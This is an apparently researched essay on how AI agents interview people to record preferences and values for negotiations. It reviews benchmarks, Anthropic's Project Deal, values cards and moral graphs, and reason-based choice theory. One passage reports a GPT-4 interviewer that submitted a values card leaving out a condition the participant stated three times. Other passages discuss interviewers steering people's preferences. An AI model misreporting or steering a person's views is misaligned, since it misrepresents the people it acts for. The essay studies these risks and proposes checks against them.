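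Suppose the organiser's agent thinks that the garden's share of the owner's combined weight for price and garden is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, each equally likely. She says that the garden matters to her, then offers 1,200 euros with the garden open. That offer would be worth 0.68, 0.76 or 0.84 to her. If the agent expects her target at this point to be 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.1, its estimates change like this:

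| Garden's share | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After the remark | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| After the remark and the offer | 5% | 29% | 66% |

The formula treats the remark and the offer as separate pieces of evidence. If the owner mentioned the garden only to explain her offer, the agent counts much the same evidence twice and becomes too confident.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated dispute between six parties over a sports facility, with GPT-4.1 playing every party. Only 21 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to at least five parties including the two with a veto, and only three were acceptable to all six. They ran 500 negotiations with each method. These are the results when all six agents estimated one another's preferences, except in the first row, where none did:

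| Method | All six agreed | At least five agreed |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit estimates | 37% | 76% |
| Language model guesses the scores directly | 32% | 69% |
| Bayesian estimates from offers only | 56% | 92% |
| Bayesian estimates from offers and remarks | 62% | 89% |

Most of the improvement came from the Bayesian estimates, and language added a little. With 500 runs each, a difference of six points would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The offers-only method did slightly better at getting five parties to agree. When only the lead party made estimates, the two methods reached full agreement in 46% and 45% of runs.

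Konishi and colleagues also measured how far the lead party's estimates were from the true scores. The average squared error was 159 with remarks, 189 without them and 163 for the language model's direct guesses. The direct guesses were nearly as accurate as the best method but led to full agreement much less often, so accuracy by this measure doesn't guarantee good proposals. The method has been tested in only one scenario, doesn't estimate the lowest score each party would accept, and assumes that people mean what they say.

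### Preferences that appear or change on the way

In most of these tests, the user has a complete set of preferences from the start and the program only has to uncover it. *ACCORD* (2026) introduces a test of language-model agents that shop or book travel for a user, in which some preferences change or appear during the conversation. The test has 100 shopping scenarios with about five preferences each and 100 travel scenarios with about eleven each. The table gives a rental example of each kind of preference and the scores of the best agent, which ran on Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A score of 1 means the agent fully satisfied every preference of that kind.

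| Kind of preference | Rental example | When the simulated user reveals it | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard underspecification | The organiser needs an outdoor tap but hasn't said so | When the agent asks about it | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Soft underspecification | He wants a third day but could do without it | He admits to being flexible when the agent reports difficulty | 0.93 | 0.93 |
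| Unachievable | He wants to pay 900 euros, which the owner has ruled out, and would settle for 1,200 | He names the fallback when the agent says his first choice isn't available | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | He learns that there is a greenhouse and wants to use it | When the agent mentions that particular feature | 0.23 | 0.65 |

GPT-5.1 played the user, following these rules. A second language model call checked each reply against the rules and the conversation so far, and triggered a new reply if it found a conflict.

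The best agents satisfied every preference in 29% of shopping scenarios and 21% of travel scenarios. Scores for soft preferences are high partly because an agent earns some credit even when it fails to satisfy one. The paper describes triggered preferences as the hardest kind in both domains. Its shopping results support this, but in travel, three of the five models, including the best, did slightly or clearly worse on unachievable preferences than on triggered ones under the standard instructions.

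Most agents asked too few questions. In shopping, the best one sent the user about two messages per completed task, although a typical scenario had almost three hidden hard preferences and the user wouldn't volunteer several at once. When the researchers made agents state before every action whether they should clarify anything with the user, the stronger models barely changed their behavior. Llama 3.1, an older and weaker model, kept asking until it ran out of turns, and the share of travel tasks it completed fell from 96% to 23%. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

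The shopping result suggests that an interviewer in a negotiation should describe what is on offer as well as ask what the party wants. The organiser can't ask for a greenhouse he doesn't know about. But the simulation can't show how such a preference forms, because the simulated user's instructions include the wish for the greenhouse from the start, and the agent only has to say the right word for the user to reveal it. A real organiser might not have wanted the greenhouse if the agent had described it less warmly.

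### Agents that interview people and then act for them

Trials with real people are rarer. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one from December 2025, in which Claude models interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each agent then had 100 dollars to spend and traded with the others without consulting the employee it represented. In the market whose results were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

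The interviews took less than ten minutes each and missed some important facts. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Anthropic was impressed by how well the agent had predicted his taste, but a second snowboard is worth much less than the first. The agent either wasn't told he had one or didn't take it into account. Asking him before the purchase would have prevented the mistake.

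Anthropic ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two, it randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a market where the median price was $12, Opus got about $2.70 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid about $2.50 less when buying it. People didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated deals by the two models as equally fair, and of the 28 who could compare a market where they had Opus with one where they had Haiku, 11 preferred the results from Haiku. A party's satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether its agent understood it and bargained well. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, so they may be unusually happy to delegate to its agents.

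Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, studied 746 people in a policy discussion rather than a trade. Each person tried three ways of dividing a budget among four priorities for AI safety: joining a discussion themselves, being interviewed by an agent that then spoke for them in a discussion, and being interviewed by a single model that wrote the budget alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. Being represented by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

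In an earlier trial with simulated people, the agents drafted policy statements in words. The simulated people were so easily satisfied that all 1,000 discussions ended at the first opportunity. Disagreement appeared only when the researchers made the agents divide a fixed budget. An interviewer could have the same problem, since the owner may approve a summary that promises "a fair price and respect for the garden" without saying whether she would take 300 euros less to have the beds.

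### Answers that depend on how someone asks

An interview could also give the owner preferences that she didn't already have, because the form of a question can affect the answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had 173 students choose between pairs of bets and later name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the two bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

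Many students chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. 127 students, or 73%, did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. One explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the chance of losing.

The organiser may pick an open garden over a third day when a mediator asks him to choose, but name a higher sum for the third day when she asks what he would pay for each. GUIDE and similar systems treat all the answers as evidence about one fixed set of weights, with some random error. If his choices favour the garden and his answers about money favour the third day, the estimate will depend on how many questions of each kind the system asked, and asking more won't bring it closer to a true value.

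A language model that interviews people also brings up considerations, gives examples and summarises what they have said, any of which could influence them. Li and colleagues tested for such influence by comparing people who had talked to GPT-4 with people who had only written a paragraph. The share answering yes to each test question was about the same in both groups. But only 20 to 30 people wrote paragraphs on each topic, so each share could easily be off by ten percentage points. The comparison would also miss changes in opposite directions that cancelled out, and the conversations lasted only five minutes.

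Anthis and colleagues did find that people's views on the budget changed significantly after each of the three processes, and changed more when people joined the discussion than when an agent spoke for them. A likely reason is that participants in the discussion heard arguments, while an interviewer mostly asks questions. Neither result shows that people simply adopt what a model suggests, since a good argument can also change someone's mind. But the results do suggest that an interviewer who argues needs closer monitoring than one who only asks questions.

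### Telling help from steering

It is sometimes right for an interviewer to influence a party. If the owner has never thought about August, she has no settled view on watering for a neutral question to discover. Pointing out that new beds dry up without water helps her, and participants in the GATE study reported that the conversations brought up things they hadn't anticipated. Not mentioning watering would also affect the deal, because the search would then treat it as worthless to her.

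The disagreement is about why her view changed. She may now care about watering because she learned something true about flower beds, in which case she should reach much the same view if someone else told her. But if she cares because the agent mentioned watering first, described it vividly or kept returning to it, a different interview would have left her with a different view.

One check is to have a second interviewer, preferably running on a different model, give the owner the same facts in another order and see whether her choices between deals stay the same. The mediator could also ask again a week later, or show her how the first interview went and ask whether she still agrees with her answers. She could also choose between a few deals before the interview begins. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people similarly choose between lotteries before writing instructions for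 an AI agent, so the researchers can compare an agent's predictions with the earlier choices. It also helps to get the party's own proposal before commenting on it, as the AI coach does in the three-person bargaining games in *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026).

With many parties, a researcher could assign interviewers at random and look at the direction of any change in what people say they want. If people consistently ended up asking for less, or wanting whatever their agents could most easily obtain, that would be a strong sign of steering, even if every conversation looked reasonable.

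None of these checks is decisive for one person. The owner may keep a view because she was steered effectively, or drop one because she forgot a good reason for it. A full transcript at least shows whether she or the interviewer first mentioned watering, and whether she gave her own reason for wanting it. Nobody can check either if the record contains only a weight of 20 for watering.

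## Recording the reasons behind preferences

Three owners could each give watering a weight of 20 for different reasons. One wants the new beds to survive August. Another promised her neighbours that the garden wouldn't look neglected this year. A third had no view and gave the answer she thought the interviewer wanted. They rank the listed deals identically, so a search treats them alike, but they would react differently if somebody proposed a gravel bed that needs no water. Gravel would suit the second owner and disappoint the first, and the third would probably wait for a hint about which answer the interviewer preferred.

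Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) think that losses of this kind call for a different sort of record. Their paper, *Full-Stack Alignment*, is about keeping AI systems and institutions, such as markets and governments, in line with what people value, and negotiation is one of five uses they propose. They criticise the two usual ways of recording what people care about, preference orders and free text.

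### What a ranking leaves out

Anything that influences a choice can affect a ranking, including habit, addiction, social pressure and fashion. Someone who puts her career before her relationships produces the same ranking whether she does so out of ambition or because her family expects it.

Economists have tried to correct for this problem. Some discard choices that people made under conditions such as addiction. Others work out what people would choose without biases, or ask which preferences people would like to have. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody still has to decide which conditions disqualify a choice and what counts as a bias, and that they can't work this out from the ranking. This seems right, but anyone who records values instead has a similar problem, because they have to decide what counts as a value.

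A ranking also leaves out the reasons behind it. Suppose one group ranks free speech above moderating harmful content, and another does the reverse. The first group may think that open debate helps people find the truth, and the second that some speech destroys the safety people need to take part in debate. They could discuss those reasons and perhaps change their minds, but the rankings alone make the disagreement look like a difference in taste. In the rental negotiation, the owner began to want the garden open when the organiser promised to keep away from her roses. He could make that promise only because he knew why she had objected.

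Some acts also matter because of what they mean to the people involved. In some communities, people bow or applaud to show respect or appreciation. A scoring function can give points for the bow without representing the respect. The written apology in the earlier example had the same problem, since the owner might not value it if she had to give a discount to get it.

Edelman and colleagues add that even people who only want a ranking need some idea of what values are like, because they can't ask about every possible comparison. To learn whether someone has integrity, an interviewer has to know that it shows in choices between truth and kindness, or in promises that have become hard to keep. This matters a great deal while someone is still drawing up the list of issues, and less once the parties have agreed on it, because the methods for choosing questions then have a finite set of deals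 to work with.

### Why a transcript isn't enough

The mediator could simply keep the transcript of the owner's interview, which contains her reasons. AI companies do something similar when they steer language models with written principles such as "be helpful". Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student who asks a model for the answers to a take-home exam. Being helpful could mean supplying the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the concepts without solving the problems. The principle doesn't determine which, and adding another, such as "be safe", can have unforeseen effects.

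Free text can also contain things that aren't values. A person who writes "Family Values" may have a considered view about child welfare, or she may be signalling which political side she is on. Her text may also include suggestions from a language model that she merely accepted.

The mediator could ask the owner to clarify anything vague. Edelman and colleagues say this only postpones the difficulty, because an interviewer with no account of what a value is can't tell when she has asked enough. That is a fair point about interviews, but they don't show that a skilled interviewer needs a formal theory to know when to stop. Their complaint doesn't apply to all language, since they exempt legal texts, which come with precedents and procedures for interpretation, and their own preferred format is also made of words.

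### Four kinds of constraint

Their alternative is a thick model of value, a structured record that keeps reasons and context. They compare it to a grammar, which determines what counts as a sentence but not what anyone should say. They describe four ways to limit what counts as a value or a norm.

The simplest way to record the reasons behind preferences is to restrict their topic or format. For example, some philosophers hold that a value is a criterion whose use is itself part of living well. On that view, an interviewer would leave out "acquiring wealth", which people mostly want for the sake of other things, and record those other things instead.

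A model can also require norms and values to be linked to practice. A leaflet in the owner's hall may tell guests to sweep the paths, but if no guest ever has and she has never minded, sweeping isn't a norm there. "Leave the roses alone" is a norm if guests expect it of one another and apologise when they break it. A value is linked to practice if the person arrived at it by dealing with real moral situations, or if people accept it as justifying what someone did.

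Tests of fitness come from theories about why people have values and norms. The philosopher David Velleman suggests that values are considerations that stay beneficial from many points of view, as honesty tends to. Social contract theorists ask whether people could justify a norm to one another. The owner would probably accept a rule that each group repairs the damage it causes, even if she were the guest. She would find it harder to justify a rule letting her cancel the night before without giving a reason.

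Finally, a model can require that a new value can be shown to improve on an old one from the point of view of the person who holds it. The new value might correct an oversight or show how to balance two conflicting values. Someone torn between honesty and tact may come to value respect for the person she is talking to, which explains when each should come first. The owner used to keep every group out of the garden and now lets in those that will look after it. If she can explain that the trouble was always carelessness rather than visitors as such, she has learned something. If she gave in because the organiser's agent kept asking, she will have no such explanation. This requirement could therefore help distinguish help from steering, although a persuasive agent could also supply the explanation.

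### Values as patterns of attention

Three of the same researchers had already built and tested a model that restricts the format. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria people use to choose that are "not merely instrumental". For example, when picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a proper conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something you care about for its own sake.

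They call each criterion that a person pays attention to when choosing an attentional policy. A policy is constitutive if the person regards attending to it as part of living well. They define a value as a set of constitutive policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

This is more specific than naming a value in one word. Klingefjord and colleagues describe three people who might all say they value honesty. One attends to the limits of her evidence, another to how the listener might misread her words, and the third to whether what she says feels true to her. If the owner and the organiser both asked for honesty, a mediator would need to know which kind each meant.

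People rarely describe their values in this way without help. They usually offer goals, rules or slogans, so Klingefjord and colleagues gave GPT-4, which conducted their interviews, several ways to get further. In the rental, its questions might be:

| Approach | Question to the owner |
|---|---|
| Similar choices | When you decide whether to let a group into the garden, what do you look for? |
| The good behind a rule | You don't allow digging near the roses. What does that rule make possible? |
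| Personal history | Which rental are you happiest to have agreed to, and what did you notice about the group beforehand? |
| Role models | Whose way of running a garden do you admire, and what would that person look for? |

In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 325*), Edelman says he would also ask which past choices were hard and why.

### A card for the owner

Suppose the owner remembers giving a reduced price to a school class that planted beans one May. In September, some of the children came back with their parents to pick the beans. The interviewer asks why she said yes. She says the teacher had asked about the soil, the class had its own tools, and planted beds look good on the hall's website.

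The interviewer now has to separate means from ends. The owner wouldn't care who brought the tools if she had enough for everyone, so the tools don't belong on the card. She would still want the beds even if the website already had all the pictures it needed, because she likes to see the garden growing. The interviewer therefore keeps the beds on the card and removes the website.

A values card has a title, a short summary and a list of attentional policies. The owner's might look like this:

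*A garden that goes on living*

Let people work in the garden in ways that leave it alive after they have gone.

- CURIOSITY about the soil and what already grows there
- PLANTS that somebody will still be looking after in August
- MOMENTS when visitors do something with their hands for the first time
- CHANCES for people to come back and see what became of their work

The owner then checks the card. She objects to the first line, because she would happily welcome a group of tired office workers with no interest in the soil, as long as they let her show them what to do. The interviewer changes "curiosity about the soil" to "willingness to learn how the garden works", and the owner approves the card.

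Under her table of points, any rental at 1,200 euros for two days with the garden open scores 80, whether the group plants fruit bushes and comes back to water them or puts out bedding plants for a photograph. The mediator can use the card to tell these two groups apart, and could add watering and a return visit as issues. The card also helps with options that nobody has rated. Tubs on the terrace would protect the roses, but they dry out faster than beds, so the mediator should ask who would water them. The card doesn't show whether the owner would give up 300 euros for any of this, so someone still has to turn it into a ranking.

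### When the check fails

An interview that Klingefjord and colleagues print in full shows how a participant's check can go wrong. The question was how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. One woman first wrote that the abortion would be murder. When the interviewer asked about her own experience, she recalled that she had once thought she was pregnant, and that she had been frightened and had given little thought to anyone else. The interviewer eventually showed her a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users live by their religious beliefs.

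She accepted the card only for Christian users, since she couldn't encourage anyone to follow what she considered a false religion. She stated this condition three times. The interviewer told her that the card wouldn't guide the chatbot's conversations with everyone, although the study was looking for values to guide a chatbot used by people of all faiths. After her third reply, it thanked her and submitted the card. The printed version omits her condition.

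The card also mentions feelings of "loyalty and blessing", which she hadn't brought up. Those words may have come from someone else's interview, because the system merged duplicates by showing participants an existing card in place of a new one when the two seemed equivalent. In a later check, 95% of participants felt that the merged card represented them well, so failures like this may be rare.

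When a card used to shape a chatbot leaves out a condition, the harm is limited because the card is one of many. In a negotiation, the missing condition could be what would stop a party from signing. An interviewer preparing for a negotiation should therefore ask when the card would be wrong and add the answer to the card.

### Building a moral graph

The study involved 500 Americans, matched to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three messages to a chatbot: the question about abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and a request to describe the weapons rioters used on 6 January 2021. They discussed what the chatbot should consider in its answer, and 97% ended up with a card. The process took a median of 15 minutes.

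To combine the cards, Klingefjord and colleagues then asked which values were wiser. They decided against a vote because they thought it would favour average values over the best ones. In their definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in some context if she no longer needs B there once she has learned to choose by A. This might be because A clarifies what was important about B or balances B with something else that matters.

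Participants applied this definition indirectly, by judging stories. GPT-4 picked pairs of values and wrote stories about people who had moved from one to the other. In one, the narrator has worn himself out trying to be disciplined. After a conversation about astronomy, he reads for hours and realises that curiosity takes him further than discipline did. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers added an edge, or arrow, from the first value to the second, labelled with a context such as "when motivation is an issue".

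The result is a moral graph. To find the leading values in each context, they used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. In its usual form, the score of a value $v$ is

$$r(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{u \to v} \frac{r(u)}{L(u)}$$

where $N$ is the number of values, the sum runs over the values $u$ with an arrow to $v$, $L(u)$ is the number of arrows leaving $u$, and $d$ is usually 0.85. A value with no outgoing arrows shares its score equally among all values. Suppose that people consider curiosity wiser than discipline, and a third value, such as a sense of purpose, wiser than curiosity. The scores are then 0.18 for discipline, 0.34 for curiosity and 0.47 for purpose. Curiosity and purpose each won one comparison, but purpose scores higher because it beat a value that had itself beaten another. This makes sense only if "wiser" carries over from one comparison to the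 next, and Klingefjord and colleagues say that this needs more research.

### Results of the study

The final graph had 85 values and 100 edges. It contained only one small cycle, in which following the judgements led back to the starting value, and participants' conflicts remained unresolved in about 4% of cases. Participants seem to have agreed remarkably often for such divisive topics, but this may be partly due to GPT-4's own consistency, since it chose the direction of every story and wrote each one to sound plausible. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by giving some participants the reverse story, in which someone tired of chasing every new interest discovers discipline.

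The researchers also hoped the method would bring out the knowledge of people with relevant experience. Sixty participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the value they most often expressed was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a ranking by simple vote count. This is the result they hoped for, but it concerns a single value in one scenario.

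In another test, participants saw a mix of values and picked the ones they thought would be wise to apply to their chosen message. They picked values from interviews about the same message 38.2% of the time, and values from interviews about other messages 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards apply beyond the situations they came from. It could also mean that many cards are too general to help much in any particular situation, which would be a bigger problem for a contract.

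The participants liked the process. 89.1% felt that it represented them well, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the others. Satisfaction was no lower among those who had started with slogans. Ratings on all the relevant questions were higher than in two comparison groups of 300 people, who had submitted and voted on comments online. However, the participants who made cards had also had a personal interview, which may have raised their ratings because people generally like being heard.

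A separate and widely quotable figure is 89%, which the researchers have described in four different ways:

| Where it appears | What 89% of participants are said to have done |
|---|---|
| Results section of the 2024 study | Agreed that their own value had ended up in a fair position |
| Abstract of the same study | Thought the final graph was fair, even if their value didn't win |
| Appendix of the same study | Endorsed the winning value ahead of their own |
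| Edelman and colleagues | Agreed that both the process and the output were fair |

The results section is the best guide, because it explains what participants saw and answered. They looked at their own value and two neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one less wise, and said whether their own value's position was fair. The appendix makes a much stronger claim but cites that section for its figure, so the claim seems to be a mistake. A person can think it fair that another value ranked above hers without preferring that value.

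### From a chatbot to a negotiation

The study's participants were choosing values for a chatbot, not negotiating. They had nothing to divide between them, and none of them risked a worse deal by being candid. Klingefjord and colleagues say that their process can't settle questions that are fundamentally about who wins and who loses, and the price of the hall is largely that kind of question.

The cards are probably more useful to negotiators than the graph. The owner and the organiser need terms that both can accept, and a card can help each side think of some. They don't need to agree on whose values are wiser, and either might resent being told whose are.

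Edelman and colleagues suggest that negotiating agents could make value-based commitments to each other. Other researchers have proposed that agents reveal their scoring functions, or that programs show each other their source code so that each can verify how the other will behave. With a value-based commitment, the organiser's agent would instead tell the owner's agent what he cares about and promise to act on it, for example by keeping alive whatever his group plants. This assumes that he means what he says. Her agent could then look for terms that serve this value as well as hers, such as a lower price in return for planting shrubs that survive a dry summer. The commitment would also guide both sides in situations the contract doesn't cover. If hail flattened the beds in July, they would know that the organiser's group ought to help replant them.

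Agents could also check whether they can justify a deal to each party and to whoever has to enforce it. Suppose a draft makes the organiser pay for any damage to the garden, including damage by storms. He might still prefer that deal to using the school gymnasium, so a search that used only his ranking could accept it. But he could reasonably object that he doesn't control the weather, and the owner may have no good answer. Such a test could also reject a deal that both parties want, though, and someone has to judge which objections are reasonable. Edelman and colleagues leave open how to run the test and how to turn value-based commitments into guarantees.

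### The super negotiator

On The Jim Rutt Show, Edelman describes a project with Jakob Foerster, who studies systems of many AI agents at Oxford, to build what Edelman calls a super negotiator. One or more agents would interview all the parties and look for a better contract than they would have found themselves. He thinks people negotiating divorces, lawsuits or peace terms consider too few possible deals and rarely ask neighbours, suppliers and others with a stake in the outcome. He sees the same problem in hiring, where a company fills a vacancy without checking whether another job there would suit the new hire better.

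In the rental, a super negotiator might interview the owner's neighbour and discover that he would water the beds in August in return for some of the vegetables. Neither party would have thought to ask him. Edelman also recognises that an agent that can build such coalitions could become very powerful, and he would want it to be open to audit and perhaps run by a non-profit.

He mentioned plans for a workshop on the project at Oxford in mid-November 2025. A list of posts by the Meaning Alignment Institute, the non-profit where Edelman, Lowe and Klingefjord work, runs to August 2025 and includes none about the super negotiator. No results from the project seem to be public, although work under another name would be easy to miss. The institute remains interested in the general area. Lowe argued at the London Alignment Workshop for building institutions that help people and AI agents coordinate,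 according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, a summary of talks from FAR.AI.

### Could a scoring function contain the reasons?

An economist might reply that utility theory can already deal with reasons by treating them as attributes of the deals. Instead of giving 40 points to an open garden, the owner could score what she hopes to get from it:

$$u(x) = U(a_1(x), a_2(x), \ldots, a_n(x))$$

Here $a_1(x)$ might be the number of plants still alive in September under deal $x$, and $a_2(x)$ the number of visitors who come back. This function could score tubs, gravel or any other new option, as long as someone can estimate the option's effects. It would also cover Edelman's own example on the podcast, in which the owner of an event space outside Berlin gives a discount to a group that teaches permaculture, a form of sustainable gardening, because what the group teaches can also be an attribute.

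Edelman and colleagues answer that representing reasons in this way would require an impractically large number of possible states, and that the theory has no rule for choosing which attributes to include. The first point is weak for a small negotiation, where a handful of attributes may be enough. The second is stronger, because both "the group brought its own tools" and "the garden is alive in September" can be attributes in utility theory, and it took the interview to show that the owner cares about only one of them for its own sake.

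The Full Stack Alignment Task Force, a group of researchers working with the institute, also complains in its research plan that others can't inspect the utility functions in standard models. This complaint doesn't apply to the owner's table of points, which a mediator can read and question line by line.

So the disagreement is more about what people ask and write down than about what a scoring function could represent. The two approaches are also compatible. Klingefjord and colleagues cite philosophers who have shown how to calculate preferences from underlying values. A sensible record for the owner would include the card, the attributes drawn from it and the points she gives them, with a note of where each came from.

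### Whose idea of a good life?

A format that excludes some answers may favour a particular view of what matters. On The Jim Rutt Show, the host asks Edelman how such a system can avoid covertly imposing its designers' values. Edelman proposes two tests. People should be able to express values they already know about, such as different styles of honesty, and they shouldn't be able to express things that clearly aren't values, such as "purple flamingos".

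These tests are useful but easy to pass if the designers choose the examples. Harder cases come from people who see values differently. The woman in the printed interview believed in obeying God's commands, and for someone like her the important thing may be to obey, whatever she notices or feels. The leading value in her part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises the individual's conscience and personal relationship with faith. Many believers would welcome this emphasis, but it isn't a neutral restatement of what she said.

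Sacred values raise a similar difficulty. A list of things to look for has no obvious place for something a party will never trade, so the record needs a separate place for refusals. For the absolutists in the studies by Ginges and colleagues, a card about respect for the land could leave out the most important fact, that an offer of money would make matters worse.

Negotiators also have good reasons that the format excludes. If the owner needs 1,137 euros to repair the roof, the money is only a means, and a strict interviewer would leave it off the card. Her agent would then know about the garden but not the roof repair. Leaving out such needs makes sense when people are choosing values for a chatbot, but a negotiation record should include them alongside the cards.

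### What nobody has tested

Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The evidence for values cards comes mainly from asking people whether they recognised themselves in the cards. Such self-reports may be unreliable, since participants' satisfaction in Anthropic's employee market was a poor guide to how well their agents had done.

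Two experiments would be more informative. In one, researchers would give strangers either a person's card, her table of points or the plain transcript, and compare how well they predict her choices between new deals. In the other, half of the pairs in a negotiation would make cards beforehand, and the rest would spend the same time on direct rating and an open question. The participants would need to negotiate over something of their own, because if the researchers gave them a table of points, their preferences would already be known.

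## Turning recorded values into a ranking of deals

One consideration on the owner's values card is plants that somebody will still be looking after in August. A search can't use that consideration until someone works out what it implies for each of the twelve deals. In this process, called compiling, the mediator predicts what each deal would lead to, judges which of the party's considerations that outcome serves, combines the judgements into a ranking, and checks the ranking with the party.

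One possible deal was 1,500 euros for two days with the garden open. When the owner assigned her points, she imagined the group planting its beds in two days and leaving the hall free on the third. The deal scored 50 for the money, 40 for the garden and 10 for the free day, which made its total of 100 the highest of any deal.

The organiser now mentions that planting takes three days. Half-planted beds are worth nothing to the owner, so she would like three days if the garden is open and two if it is closed. Her values haven't changed, but one of her predictions was wrong.

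A mediator who keeps predictions and values separate can ask the right person about each. Only the owner can say what finished beds are worth to her, but the organiser knows more about planting. If a prediction is uncertain, the mediator can weight each outcome's value by its probability. For example, if finished beds are worth 50 points and the group has an 80% chance of finishing them in three days, the beds add 0.8 × 50 = 40 points to the deal's score.

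### Why separate points no longer fit

These are the owner's new points for the garden and the length together:

| | Two days | Three days |
|---|---|---|
| Garden open | 10 | 40 |
| Garden closed | 10 | 0 |

The price still adds 0, 30 or 50 points. She prefers three days when the garden is open and two days when it is closed, so no additive score can give her ranking. An additive score gives the length its own points, $v_L$, whether the garden is open or closed. If the price is fixed and only the length changes, the garden's points cancel. Her first preference then requires $v_L(3) > v_L(2)$ and her second requires $v_L(2) > v_L(3)$, which can't both be true.

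Her old table still gives the right score for nine of the twelve deals. It overrates the other three, those with the garden open for two days, by 40 points each. One of these is the table's top deal, 1,500 euros for two days with the garden open, which it scores at 100 points although the deal is now worth 60. The table therefore ranks this deal above 1,200 euros for three days with the garden open, which is worth 70 points and which the owner now prefers.

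### Giving the points to reasons

The mediator can repair the score by giving points to the owner's reasons instead of to the options. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, provide a formal account of how reasons lead to preferences. They define a motivating reason as a proposition that can affect a person's preference for the alternatives of which it is true. Let $M$ be the set of reasons that motivate the owner, and $M(x)$ the ones that are true of deal $x$. Then

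$$x \succsim_M y \iff M(x) \geq M(y)$$

The symbol $\succsim_M$ means "ranks at least as high as", and $\geq$ is a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of reasons. So $x$ ranks at least as high as $y$ when the reasons true of $x$ weigh at least as much as those true of $y$.

Dietrich and List prove that a single weighing relation can produce all of a person's rankings, whatever happens to motivate her, exactly when two axioms hold:

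1. If the same motivating reasons are true of two alternatives, she is indifferent between them.
2. If new reasons begin to motivate her but none of them is true of either alternative, her preference between those two stays the same.

Adding up weights is a special case. Suppose the owner gives 40 points to "the group finishes the beds" and 10 to "the hall is free on the third day". The price adds its points as before. The same two weights produce both her old scores and her new ones:

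| | If planting takes two days | If planting takes three days |
|---|---|---|
| Open, two days | 40 + 10 = 50 | 10 |
| Open, three days | 40 | 40 |
| Closed, two days | 10 | 10 |
| Closed, three days | 0 | 0 |

If the organiser brought enough helpers to finish in two days, the mediator could return to the first column without asking the owner anything.

The axioms also help the mediator check the record. The first implies that the owner should be indifferent between an open and a closed garden if the price is the same and the rental lasts two days. If she says she would hate to look at half-dug beds all summer, the mediator has missed a reason. The second axiom reduces the number of questions the mediator has to ask. Adding watering as an issue increases the number of deals from 12 to 24 and the number of pairs from 66 to 276. If watering then becomes a reason for her, her preferences between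 the original 12 deals shouldn't change, so the mediator only has to consider the other 210 pairs.

Dietrich and List discuss an apparent counterexample to the second axiom. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. Neither serves wine, yet once he starts to care about whether dinner comes with Bordeaux, he prefers the vegan restaurant. They reply that he must also have begun to care about sophisticated food, which only the vegan restaurant serves. This is plausible, but it makes the axiom hard to test, because anyone can explain away a violation by adding another reason.

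The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes the theory as a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory, which scores options by their attributes, with some added flexibility. That seems right for the table above, since "finished beds" is an attribute with a weight. The added flexibility is that the set $M$ can change. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) says that preferences may change when new properties of the alternatives become salient to a person. An interviewer could have this effect on the owner by mentioning August. The theory can represent her new ranking, but it doesn't settle whether watering ought to count.

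It can also help to locate a disagreement. If the owner ran the hall with a sister who ranked the deals differently, the two might care about different things, or care about the same things but weigh them differently. Dietrich and List think deliberation can resolve the first kind of disagreement, but leave open how far it can change the weights.

### Other rules for combining considerations

With weights, enough of one consideration can make up for a lack of another. A party may not think that way, and the choice of rule can decide which deal comes out on top. Call 1,500 euros for two days with the garden open the short deal, and 1,200 euros for three days with the garden open the long deal. Different rules rank them differently:

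| Rule | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate points for each issue | Short deal, by 100 to 70 | The open garden gets 40 points even if the group can't finish planting |
| Strict priority, price first | Short deal | It pays more, and nothing else matters |
| Strict priority, finished beds first | Long deal | The group finishes the beds only in the long deal |
| Thresholds for price and beds | Long deal | Both deals pay for the roof repair, but only the long one produces finished beds |
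| Conditional preferences without numbers | Neither | The owner hasn't compared the beds with money |
| Joint points for garden and length | Long deal, by 70 to 60 | An open garden is valuable only with the third day |

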